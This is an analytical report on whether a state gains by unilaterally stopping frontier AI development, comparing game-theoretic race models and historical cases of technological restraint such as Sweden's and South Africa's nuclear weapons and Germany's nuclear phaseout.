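In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign numerical payoffs to the view that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is such a dilemma, then argue against it. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

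| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races either way, and so does B, which leaves them with 2 each when they could have had 3. Talks alone can't help much, because a government that fully trusted its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own. An agreement would need penalties large enough to make holding back the better choice.

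In a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the choice whether to build superintelligence has this form, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

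Both sides holding back and both sides racing are now stable outcomes, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Talks can determine which one occurs, because each government would stop if it had good evidence that the other had stopped. A could also bind itself to hold back if B does, and B would then gain by accepting.

Which game applies depends largely on how likely developers are to lose control of their AI and how bad that would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates the point at which one game becomes the other. If losing control would be k times as bad as winning is good, a state whose rival has stopped should also stop once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 10% for k = 9 and 50% for k = 1. The harm of losing the race is not in the formula because a state can't lose to a rival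 that has stopped.

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who favour racing and conclude that the race is a trust game. If superintelligence could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would be ruinous for the country that built it. A rival that expected a country to build it would have reason to attack first. Even if neither happened, the few people who controlled the superintelligence could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

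In both tables, a state gets its worst payoff by holding back while its rival races, so neither gives it a reason to stop alone. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Suppose also that it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as a loss of control. It then faces a 10% chance of disaster if it builds and a 20% chance if it stops, so it builds. Stopping would be better only if the chance of China building one were below 10%.

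### A model in which stopping alone can pay

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In this model, several teams compete and each chooses how much care to take, but taking more care slows a team down. The winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Teams take more risks when they are more hostile to one another and, less obviously, when they know more about each other's progress. A disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a completely hostile rival.

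Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race, and then one of them builds superintelligence. The result depends on five quantities:

- s is the safety level, or the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win counts as 1 and a safe loss as 1 − W, so if W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
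- C is the cost of lost control on the same scale. Both states pay it, whichever of them caused it.
- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 when the two are level.
- σ is uncertainty. When it is low, the stronger side almost always wins.

Roussel and colleagues base their rough figure of a 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as human extinction.

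A state's expected payoff is s − (1 − s)C if it wins and s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C if it loses, where s is the winner's safety level. Pausing makes a state less likely to win but removes the danger of catastrophe if it does. With σ = 0.2 and two equal states, pausing while the rival races cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 32%. It also cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%, because the pausing state still wins about a third of the time.

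The leader should pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

Here B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost a state gets from racing while the other pauses, and P = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The follower's condition is the same, except that P is the leader's chance of winning.

If s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, then B is 0.75 and the terms before P multiply to about 6.3. At parity P is 0.5, so pausing is in a state's interest if C is at least about 2.2, meaning that losing control is at least about 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2, a little more than the 0.15 gained by racing, its threshold falls to about 0.7 and the follower's rises to about 3.6. The leader can be more careful because it still wins 56% of the time if it pauses.

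Each state also has a lower threshold for pausing when its rival pauses too. Together the thresholds produce what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds. For the same values of s, W and σ, their formulas give these ranges:

| World | Stable outcome | C at parity | C with the leader 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 0.8 | Below 0.7 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 0.8 to 2.2 | None |
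| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | None | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 2.2 | Above 1.6 |

In Subversion, the case that opponents of a unilateral pause fear, the leader pauses in its own interest and the follower uses the opportunity to overtake. If C is between 1.6 and 3.6, the follower would race if the leader did. But the leader pauses whatever the follower does, so the follower does better by pausing too.

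The thresholds are very sensitive to σ. At parity with W = 1, the cost that justifies pausing alone is about 8.9 if σ = 0.1, 2.2 if σ = 0.2, and roughly zero if σ = 0.5. Reducing the prize W to 0.7 lowers the threshold at σ = 0.1 from 8.9 to 5.9. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the states always wins. In effect, σ measures how much luck decides the winner, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

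Roussel and colleagues argue that governments perceive C as higher than before, citing opinion polls, warnings from researchers and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government thinks C is above a particular threshold. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real states choose repeatedly, have domestic politics to consider, and might keep building after a rival has won.

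### Giving up for good

A state that pauses in this model is still in the race. Like a very careful developer, it is less likely to win, but any win would be safe. A state that permanently ended frontier development would have no chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues do not analyse that case, so the calculation below is new, although it uses their payoffs.

Let p be the state's chance of winning if it races. If it abstains and its rival's risk stays the same, the chance of catastrophe is still 15%, because some racer wins in either case. The state gives up s × p × W and gains nothing. At parity with W = 1, the loss is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, almost half the value of a safe win, and it would be the same if C were 1,000.

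Abstaining can be in a state's interest only if it makes the rival safer, either by making it more careful or by slowing it down so that safety research has more time. The rival's risk must fall by more than s × p × W/(C + 1 − W). With W = 1, C = 5 and p = 0.5, a risk of 15% must fall to below 6.5%. The table gives this limit for other cases with W = 1.

| Chance of winning given up (p) | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 10 | C = 50 |
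|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| 50% | Never pays | 6.5% | 10.8% | 14.2% |
| 73% | Never pays | 2.6% | 8.8% | 13.8% |

The bottom row shows a leader ahead by Δ = 0.2. In the original model, this leader found it easier to pause than its rival did, because it would probably win anyway. If stopping means giving up any chance of winning, the leader has the most to lose and needs the largest change in its rival for stopping to be in its interest. A country with little chance of winning needs only a small change, but it is also less likely to influence the leading developers.

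The rival might well develop AI more safely if the state abstained. If it had no other competitor and believed the abstention was permanent, it would win whatever it did. In the model, it would then have no reason to accept any risk, and abstaining at parity would be in the state's interest for any C above about 2.8. Real rivals are less likely to stop taking risks entirely. Chinese companies would still be competing with each other, and their government might expect a later American president to restart development.

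### RAND's model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one reckless country is enough to endanger everyone. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If at least one accelerates, each country loses c.

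Accelerating while a rival stays at the baseline pace adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game much like the trust game. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 1.6.

If the rival is already accelerating, however, both countries suffer the harm c either way. A country that holds back loses 1.6 and avoids none of that harm, so accelerating is its best reply no matter how large c is. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In this example, holding back alone would be in a country's interest if its own acceleration would add more than 1.6 to the shared harm.

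They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with each earning returns from less advanced AI in the meantime. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best while AGI seems distant, because a country that breaks the truce then loses many rounds of returns from cooperation. It works only if the countries can detect cheating and if mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual acceleration, which is doubtful if faster development brings more customers. As AGI gets closer, the prize for finishing first matters more and the truce becomes harder to keep.

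A later RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation. This paper too finds these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### The case that racing dominates

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even an enormous danger will not stop it. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe, I the cost of deployment and S the share of the value that goes to the loser. The two sides then expect:

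- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], whatever the value of D. Suppose the loser gets nothing, π = 0.85, I = 1 and D = 50. The state would then rather deploy first than second if AGI is worth more than about 1.2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 10. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D were 500, the region would extend from about 1.2 to about 89.

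The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that, if the state held back, its rival would deploy an equally risky system at the same moment. If nobody deployed, or the rival deployed later and more safely, the two catastrophe terms would differ and D would matter again. Tan accepts that a large shared loss can produce cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, and attributes the difference to timing. Countries in that model choose before a race begins, while those in Tan's are already in one.

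A large D can even encourage racing. If a state believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the benefit of going first grows by D times the difference in safety. With D = 50 and a difference of five percentage points, that adds 2.5, more than twice the cost of deployment. Tan notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all justified their own companies' work in roughly this way. Sharing the prize would do more to discourage racing than frightening the competitors, because the advantage of going first disappears as the loser's share approaches half.

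Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve to deter an attack. Ash argues that building AGI and using it are the same action, so a country that had given it up could not retaliate against one that built it in secret. This is a serious objection to trusting a treaty without inspections, though it matters less if development is hard to hide or takes many months to produce a decisive advantage.

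Other versions get their result more directly from the payoffs they assume. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone must lose by this measure, because the formula has no term for catastrophe. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, ranks advanced AI above climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how hard coordination is. Dasdan's computer-checked proofs establish what follows if each country always does better by racing, but they cannot establish that governments' actual payoffs fit this assumption.

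### The case that racing provokes the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two numbers in their original prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several disasters more likely, including nuclear war and AI that escapes human control. Racing also weakens safety research. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

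They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance, particularly if a rival can steal the leader's model. Racing and holding back now have the same payoff against a rival that holds back. But against a rival that races, racing still brings 1 and holding back brings 0, so racing is never the worse choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion against racing therefore also depends on a country's choice affecting what its rival does. Suppose B is certain to race if A does, so A gets 1 by racing. If A holds back, it gets 3 if B also holds back and 0 if B races, so holding back is better for A if B would respond in kind more than a third of the time. With the original payoffs, B would have to do so more than two-thirds of the time. These fractions are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only the order of their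 numbers to matter. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

In 2025, they thought that no real race to AGI had begun. They pointed to modest government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many frontier models with open weights. A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to work on AI safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China. A government could follow this advice without abstaining, by adding precautions while its companies kept building frontier AI.

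### A pause by the leader

In most of these models, each state chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two competitors change speed at any moment. The competitors are profit-seeking companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI can advance at full speed. The danger of a catastrophe, which would end both companies' profits, depends on how far the most advanced AI has moved beyond what that research can handle.

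In this model, only the most advanced AI adds to the danger, so a follower's progress adds none until it catches up. The leader can therefore reduce the danger by pausing alone, and it can restart at any time. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing throughout. Once the two are level, both pause if they are not too far beyond the threshold.

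Whether this strategy is stable depends on the risk. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research and more patient companies also favour pacing. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives should be more willing to pause.

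Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and China's pace doesn't change. If safety researchers needed four months to catch up with the best American models, the United States could pause for that long and still be ahead. If they needed eight months, Chinese developers would draw level a month before the researchers caught up, and that last month would be safe only if China paused too. This reasoning supports a short pause by a leader much better than it supports permanent abstention.

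Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking the truce becomes more attractive. This is a practical problem for the United States and China, because developers can use models internally for months before outsiders learn what the models can do.

### Which inputs drive the disagreement

The models differ most in what they assume about a rival that keeps racing.

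| Model | Can stopping alone pay against a racing rival? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if C is high enough | A pausing state can still win, and wins safely |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, for a leader, for a time | Only the most advanced AI creates danger |
| Katzke and Futerman | No | Falling behind is as bad as catastrophe, or nearly so |
| Abraham and colleagues | No | One accelerating country causes the full danger |
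| Tan | No | The rival deploys an equally risky system anyway |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Not if the rival is certain to race | Restraint pays by making the rival less likely to race |

In all of these cases, it matters how much the winner gains. A state gives up far more by stopping if AI brings permanent military dominance than if it brings ordinary commercial advantages, because the loser would still get much of the commercial benefit.

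Agreement on how bad a catastrophe would be does not by itself settle whether a state should abstain. Suppose a government has an even chance of winning the race and thinks losing control would be 100 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Permanent abstention would be in its interest if it lowered the rival's risk of losing control from 15% to just under 14.6%. But if the government's own developers were the more careful ones, abstaining could easily raise the overall risk. For example, if American developers had a 10% chance of losing control and Chinese developers 20%, a race at even odds would carry a 15% risk, and American abstention would raise it to 20% unless China became more careful. A government that fears extinction therefore needs to know, above all, how its rival would respond, which each of these models has to assume.

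## Which countries have given up a powerful technology while others kept it?

Game theory can show when a state would gain by stopping, but not whether governments actually stop when they would gain by it. Some researchers have therefore searched the history of technology for cases of restraint.

### Two surveys of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, left unbuilt or abandoned. Maas's ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to AI were subjective, and many of the cases still needed proper study.

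*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas's essay on the project, describes technologies that were abandoned or left unused. States started or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological "death dust". Some cases hardly count as restraint, such as English mill owners ignoring mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas found only a few cases that seem to have been motivated by concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

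The research group AI Impacts used a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to investigate. Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries resisting nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It also lists about a dozen plausible cases that nobody had investigated.

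Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concluded that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and that memorable accidents help those norms last for decades. But norms are often local, which is why France built many nuclear reactors while Italy banned them. Korzekwa's main doubt was about who would have received the benefits. A power company earns nothing from the lives saved by replacing coal with nuclear power, so it was less tempted to build reactors than the technology's total value would imply.

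Neither survey can give a success rate, because both started from cases where somebody held back. Maas thinks the list is probably too short, since unbuilt technologies leave few records and people later assume they would never have worked. A survey could also count a technology as held back when it failed on its merits. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* looks instead at opponents of new technologies, beginning with a monk who complained to the Doge of Venice about printing in the 1470s, and finds that they rarely won.

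It also matters whether the technology already exists. Heninger's essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it spreading, because once it exists other countries can copy the design and see the benefits. Weapons that nobody built are therefore weak evidence about a state that gives up a technology its rivals already have. Sweden, South Africa, Germany and Tokugawa Japan are closer precedents, although the Japanese case is disputed.

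### Sweden's nuclear weapons programme

Sweden's armed forces asked for a study of nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a programme that aimed to build 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading army. A state-controlled company designed its civilian reactors so that they could also produce plutonium for bombs. Sweden was neutral and had no ally committed to defending it.

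Sweden's commander-in-chief called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954, which divided the governing Social Democrats. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who at first favoured the bomb, dealt with the split by repeatedly postponing a decision. From 1958 parliament paid for "protection" research into defending the country against nuclear attack, and scientists used it as cover to keep studying weapon designs. The delay gave opponents time to organise. Support among Swedes for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69%.

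Sweden's armed forces lost interest too. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried about paying for its new fighter. The United States added pressure by selling Sweden missile systems and cheap enriched uranium, on condition that none of the uranium went into weapons. The American fuel removed Sweden's commercial reason to run the heavy-water reactors that best suited a weapons programme.

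Sweden signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in August 1968 and ratified it in 1970. Jonter judged in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968* (2010) that Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. It still had no plant to extract plutonium from used fuel and no secure supply of heavy water.

Sources disagree about whether the United States promised to protect Sweden. OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026) states that the United States secretly gave Sweden security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees. Jonter found an American policy document from 1960 that favoured helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, but no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. Swedish commanders came to believe in American protection anyway, and Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, called this logic "most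 astonishing". If Jonter is right, Sweden gave up the bomb partly because it expected protection that the United States had not promised.

Stopping probably saved Sweden money, because it could not afford both nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. It accepted a higher risk if the Soviet Union attacked, but no attack came. Sweden has not restarted the programme, but since joining NATO in 2024 it has had formal American protection. In January 2026, 68% of Swedes opposed Swedish nuclear weapons and 17% supported them, according to OSW. Sweden has also begun working with France on nuclear deterrence. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, reported that the two countries trained together in November without using nuclear weapons.

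### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. President F.W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the government had decided in 1974 to build a small deterrent and had finished six of seven planned devices (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). Each contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

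South Africa's government mainly wanted the bombs to make Western countries help it in a crisis. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian 1995) describes a three-stage strategy. South Africa would first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb, then tell the United States privately that it did, and finally carry out a test if nobody intervened. In late 1988, with Cuban tank brigades near the Namibian border, workers reopened a test shaft in the Kalahari in case a new ceasefire failed.

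The ceasefire held, and an agreement in December 1988 provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia to become independent. De Klerk became president the next year, and in February 1990 he ordered the bombs destroyed. In the speech, he explained that a deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. Pabian suspected that the government also feared that extremists, black or white, might inherit the weapons after white rule ended, though it never admitted this motive.

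Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews and found some support for explanations based on security, bureaucratic interests and economic pressure. Liberman also thought the original threat had been remote and the bombs of limited use. South Africa may therefore have given up weapons it had never much needed.

South Africa had no ally to replace its nuclear deterrent, but its main foreign enemy was leaving. The weapons programme had cost about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*, and the government recovered the uranium to make medical isotopes. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

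South Africa has not tried to rebuild its bombs, although it kept highly enriched uranium, the ingredient that is hardest to make. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) cites an estimate that the country had 450 to 600 kilograms of it unused at the end of 2002, in a vault under constant international surveillance. By weight, that would be enough for 7 to 12 bombs of the old design, though some of it may not be enriched enough. Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024) reports that the energy minister confirmed the country still had a stockpile.

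### Germany's nuclear power stations

Germany gave up civilian nuclear power, while its neighbour France kept it. A government of Social Democrats and Greens first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'* reports that a new law closed eight reactors that August, and the last three shut in April 2023.

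Germany's anti-nuclear movement had been strong since the 1970s and grew after Chernobyl's fallout reached the country in 1986. The Fukushima disaster turned that opposition into a decision to give up nuclear power, which nearly every party in parliament supported.

Germany could replace the lost electricity with coal, gas, renewables and imports. Nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010, but the last three plants supplied only about 5% (Zimová 2026, *German chancellor*). The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was costing about $12 billion a year. They attributed more than 70% of that to deaths from air pollution, because coal plants had replaced much of the nuclear output.

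Germany's leaders now regret the country's nuclear phaseout but have not reversed it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. Two months later he called it "irreversible", according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026). Defence24 reported that when energy prices rose that spring, the government turned to gas and possibly coal.

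In June a group of former plant managers and technical experts told the German government that a restart was feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). But owners are dismantling all the reactors, which makes a restart harder each year. Merz's own party has proposed studying a restart and the far-right AfD supports one, while the Greens remain opposed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*. In early December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the main open question.

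### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan later went back to the sword by choice. The Tokugawa family, which won control of the country in 1600, made gunsmiths work under government licence and gradually ordered fewer guns. Perrin attributed the change partly to culture, since samurai valued the sword and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained warrior. Japan's islands were also hard to invade.

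Perrin taught English literature and intended the book partly as a lesson for the nuclear age. Historians of Japan have disputed its central claim. Tsukamoto Manabu and David Howell found that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their castles, and samurai continued to study gunnery. On this account, the "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" in the Verfassungsblog essay was a system of licences and controls.

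Japanese firearms did largely stop improving. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1860s, so its rulers had little reason to buy better weapons. Many Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks in the 1850s, when Western armies were adopting modern rifles. The sea kept foreign armies away, and the Tokugawa controlled the lords who might have started an arms race at home.

This did Japan little harm until American warships arrived in 1853 and Western governments forced it to accept unequal treaties. Better handguns would not have prevented that, because Japan also lacked modern ships, heavy guns and industry. Japan then rearmed quickly, and by 1868 the government and its domestic rivals were fighting each other with Western rifles they had bought.

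### How the cases compare

| Case | Military value | Outside protection | Ease of reversal | Domestic support for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | High if the Soviet Union attacked | American help, assumed but apparently not promised | A few years' work in 1968 | Strong by 1965 |
| South Africa | Limited | No ally, but Cuban troops were leaving | Uranium remains; weapon parts and designs do not | Untested, because few people knew |
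| Germany | None directly | Imported electricity and other fuels | Disputed, and harder each year | Strong in 2011, much weaker by 2023 |
| Tokugawa Japan | High in civil war, low in peacetime | The sea | Fairly easy | Useful to the rulers; wider opinion unknown |

A fair test of the sceptical view that states give up only what they do not need has to look at what leaders believed before they decided. If the only evidence that a state did not need something is that it gave it up, no case could count against the view.

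South Africa fits the claim well, because the Angolan settlement came before the decision to disarm. Japan fits too, since its guns stopped improving during a long peace. Sweden fits less clearly because the Soviet Union was still a threat in 1968, although Swedish leaders had become more confident of American help and more aware of the problems a bomb would cause them at home and abroad. Germany contradicts the claim if "need" includes large economic benefits, since its chancellor says that the country lacks generating capacity.

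In all four cases, no government gave up something it believed at the time was essential to its survival. If American leaders agree with Bessent that the country's future depends on beating China in AI, none of these cases is a precedent for stopping. Germany is a better precedent for a government that regards AI as valuable but replaceable.

Abstention did not last longest where it was hardest to undo. South Africa still has bomb material but shows no sign of wanting a bomb, while Germany is dismantling its reactors despite a growing campaign to bring them back. Sweden and South Africa had good reasons not to restart their bomb programs, since they had joined a treaty with inspections, gained from trade and cooperation, and faced no new threat that seemed to require a bomb. Germany's exit from nuclear power has outlasted much of its public support because returning would take money, time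 and agreement among divided parties. Japan's case suggests that restraint can end quickly when a stronger foreign power appears.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Sweden's position resembled that of a middle power today. It depended on American technology, and the United States made it easier to give up the bomb by offering a substitute. But Sweden could give up bombs and keep nuclear power, while a frontier AI model that writes useful software may also be good at finding security flaws. A middle power that gave up building such models would have to buy both abilities from abroad and could lose them suddenly, as the export order of June 2026 showed.

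Sweden also had time, taking 14 years to go from public debate to signing the NPT, whereas the American lead in AI is about seven months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two countries, finds that even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the rival would later need to catch up.

South Africa's president, F.W. de Klerk, could end the bomb programme by order because a state company ran it and it had no customers. To end frontier AI development, an American president would have to stop several private companies with paying users and powerful investors. This would also be harder to verify. De Klerk appointed a physics professor to confirm that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for and that all the design information had been destroyed, but no auditor could be as sure that nobody had kept a copy of a model's weights. A government might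 still want to get rid of a dangerous AI system before the next government could use it, which is South Africa's suspected motive for giving up the bomb.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the closest match to frontier AI on commercial value and private ownership. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, a small fraction of what the biggest American technology companies spend on compute. Reactors are also easy to recognise, whereas Korzekwa warned that officials might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. A reactor that closed in 2023 would still produce the same electricity if it restarted, while a frontier model from 2023 is now badly out of date.

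If Perrin's critics are right, Japan kept its guns but mostly stopped improving them. This is similar to a ban on frontier training that lets people keep using existing models. Distance protected Japan from the consequences for about two centuries, but an attacker using a better foreign model could reach an abstaining country over the internet within months.

Abstention may also reduce the danger from AI less than it reduced the danger from nuclear power. Germany removed some of its risk by closing its own reactors, although an accident in a neighbouring country could still harm it. Korzekwa points out that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a country that stopped would be safer from other developers' systems only if its decision changed what those developers did.

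In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas listed features that had helped states hold back alone, including a long development period with no profitable product along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Maas thought in 2022 that these were weak or absent in AI. Public aversion has since grown, as the data-centre moratoria show, but AI companies earn money from each new model and no single institution controls the field.

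Governments may also have less freedom to postpone the choice than Erlander did. His delays left Sweden free to decide either way, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread to more countries and companies automate AI research.

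## Does one country's restraint lead others to follow?

Political scientists have argued since the Cold War about whether restraint spreads between military rivals, and economists have asked the same question about pollution. The political science theory predicts that rivals will sometimes follow, while the economic theory predicts that other countries will do less to limit their own pollution than before.

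### Why a rival might follow

A rival may be racing to develop AI out of fear. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that China's government must feel considerable insecurity because the United States is likely to reach superintelligence first, and he calls this fear rational. If fear drives China, an American halt would remove much of its reason to hurry. But a halt would not discourage a government that wanted AI for profit or dominance, and neither country can be sure what the other wants.

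Kydd (2000) used game theory to show how two distrustful states could find out. In Kydd's model, each state is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A benign state would rather return its rival's restraint than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
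|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Neither holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state holds back | −1 | −1 |

If the states chose only once, a benign state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to be benign. Kydd lets them choose twice, with different stakes each time. Let t be the chance, below one half, that each gives to the other being benign, and let a be the stakes of the first choice as a fraction of the second. With these payoffs, holding back in the first round proves that a state is benign if

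2t ≤ a ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

Below this range, a hostile state would also hold back, to win trust and exploit it later. Above it, even a benign state would not take the risk. If t is 20%, the stakes of the first step must be between 40% and 67% of the later stakes. If t is 10%, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%. Some suitable first step always exists, but states that deeply distrust each other would have to judge its size almost exactly.

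Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. Benign players recognised each other best when the first round's stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust hindered cooperation more than predicted.

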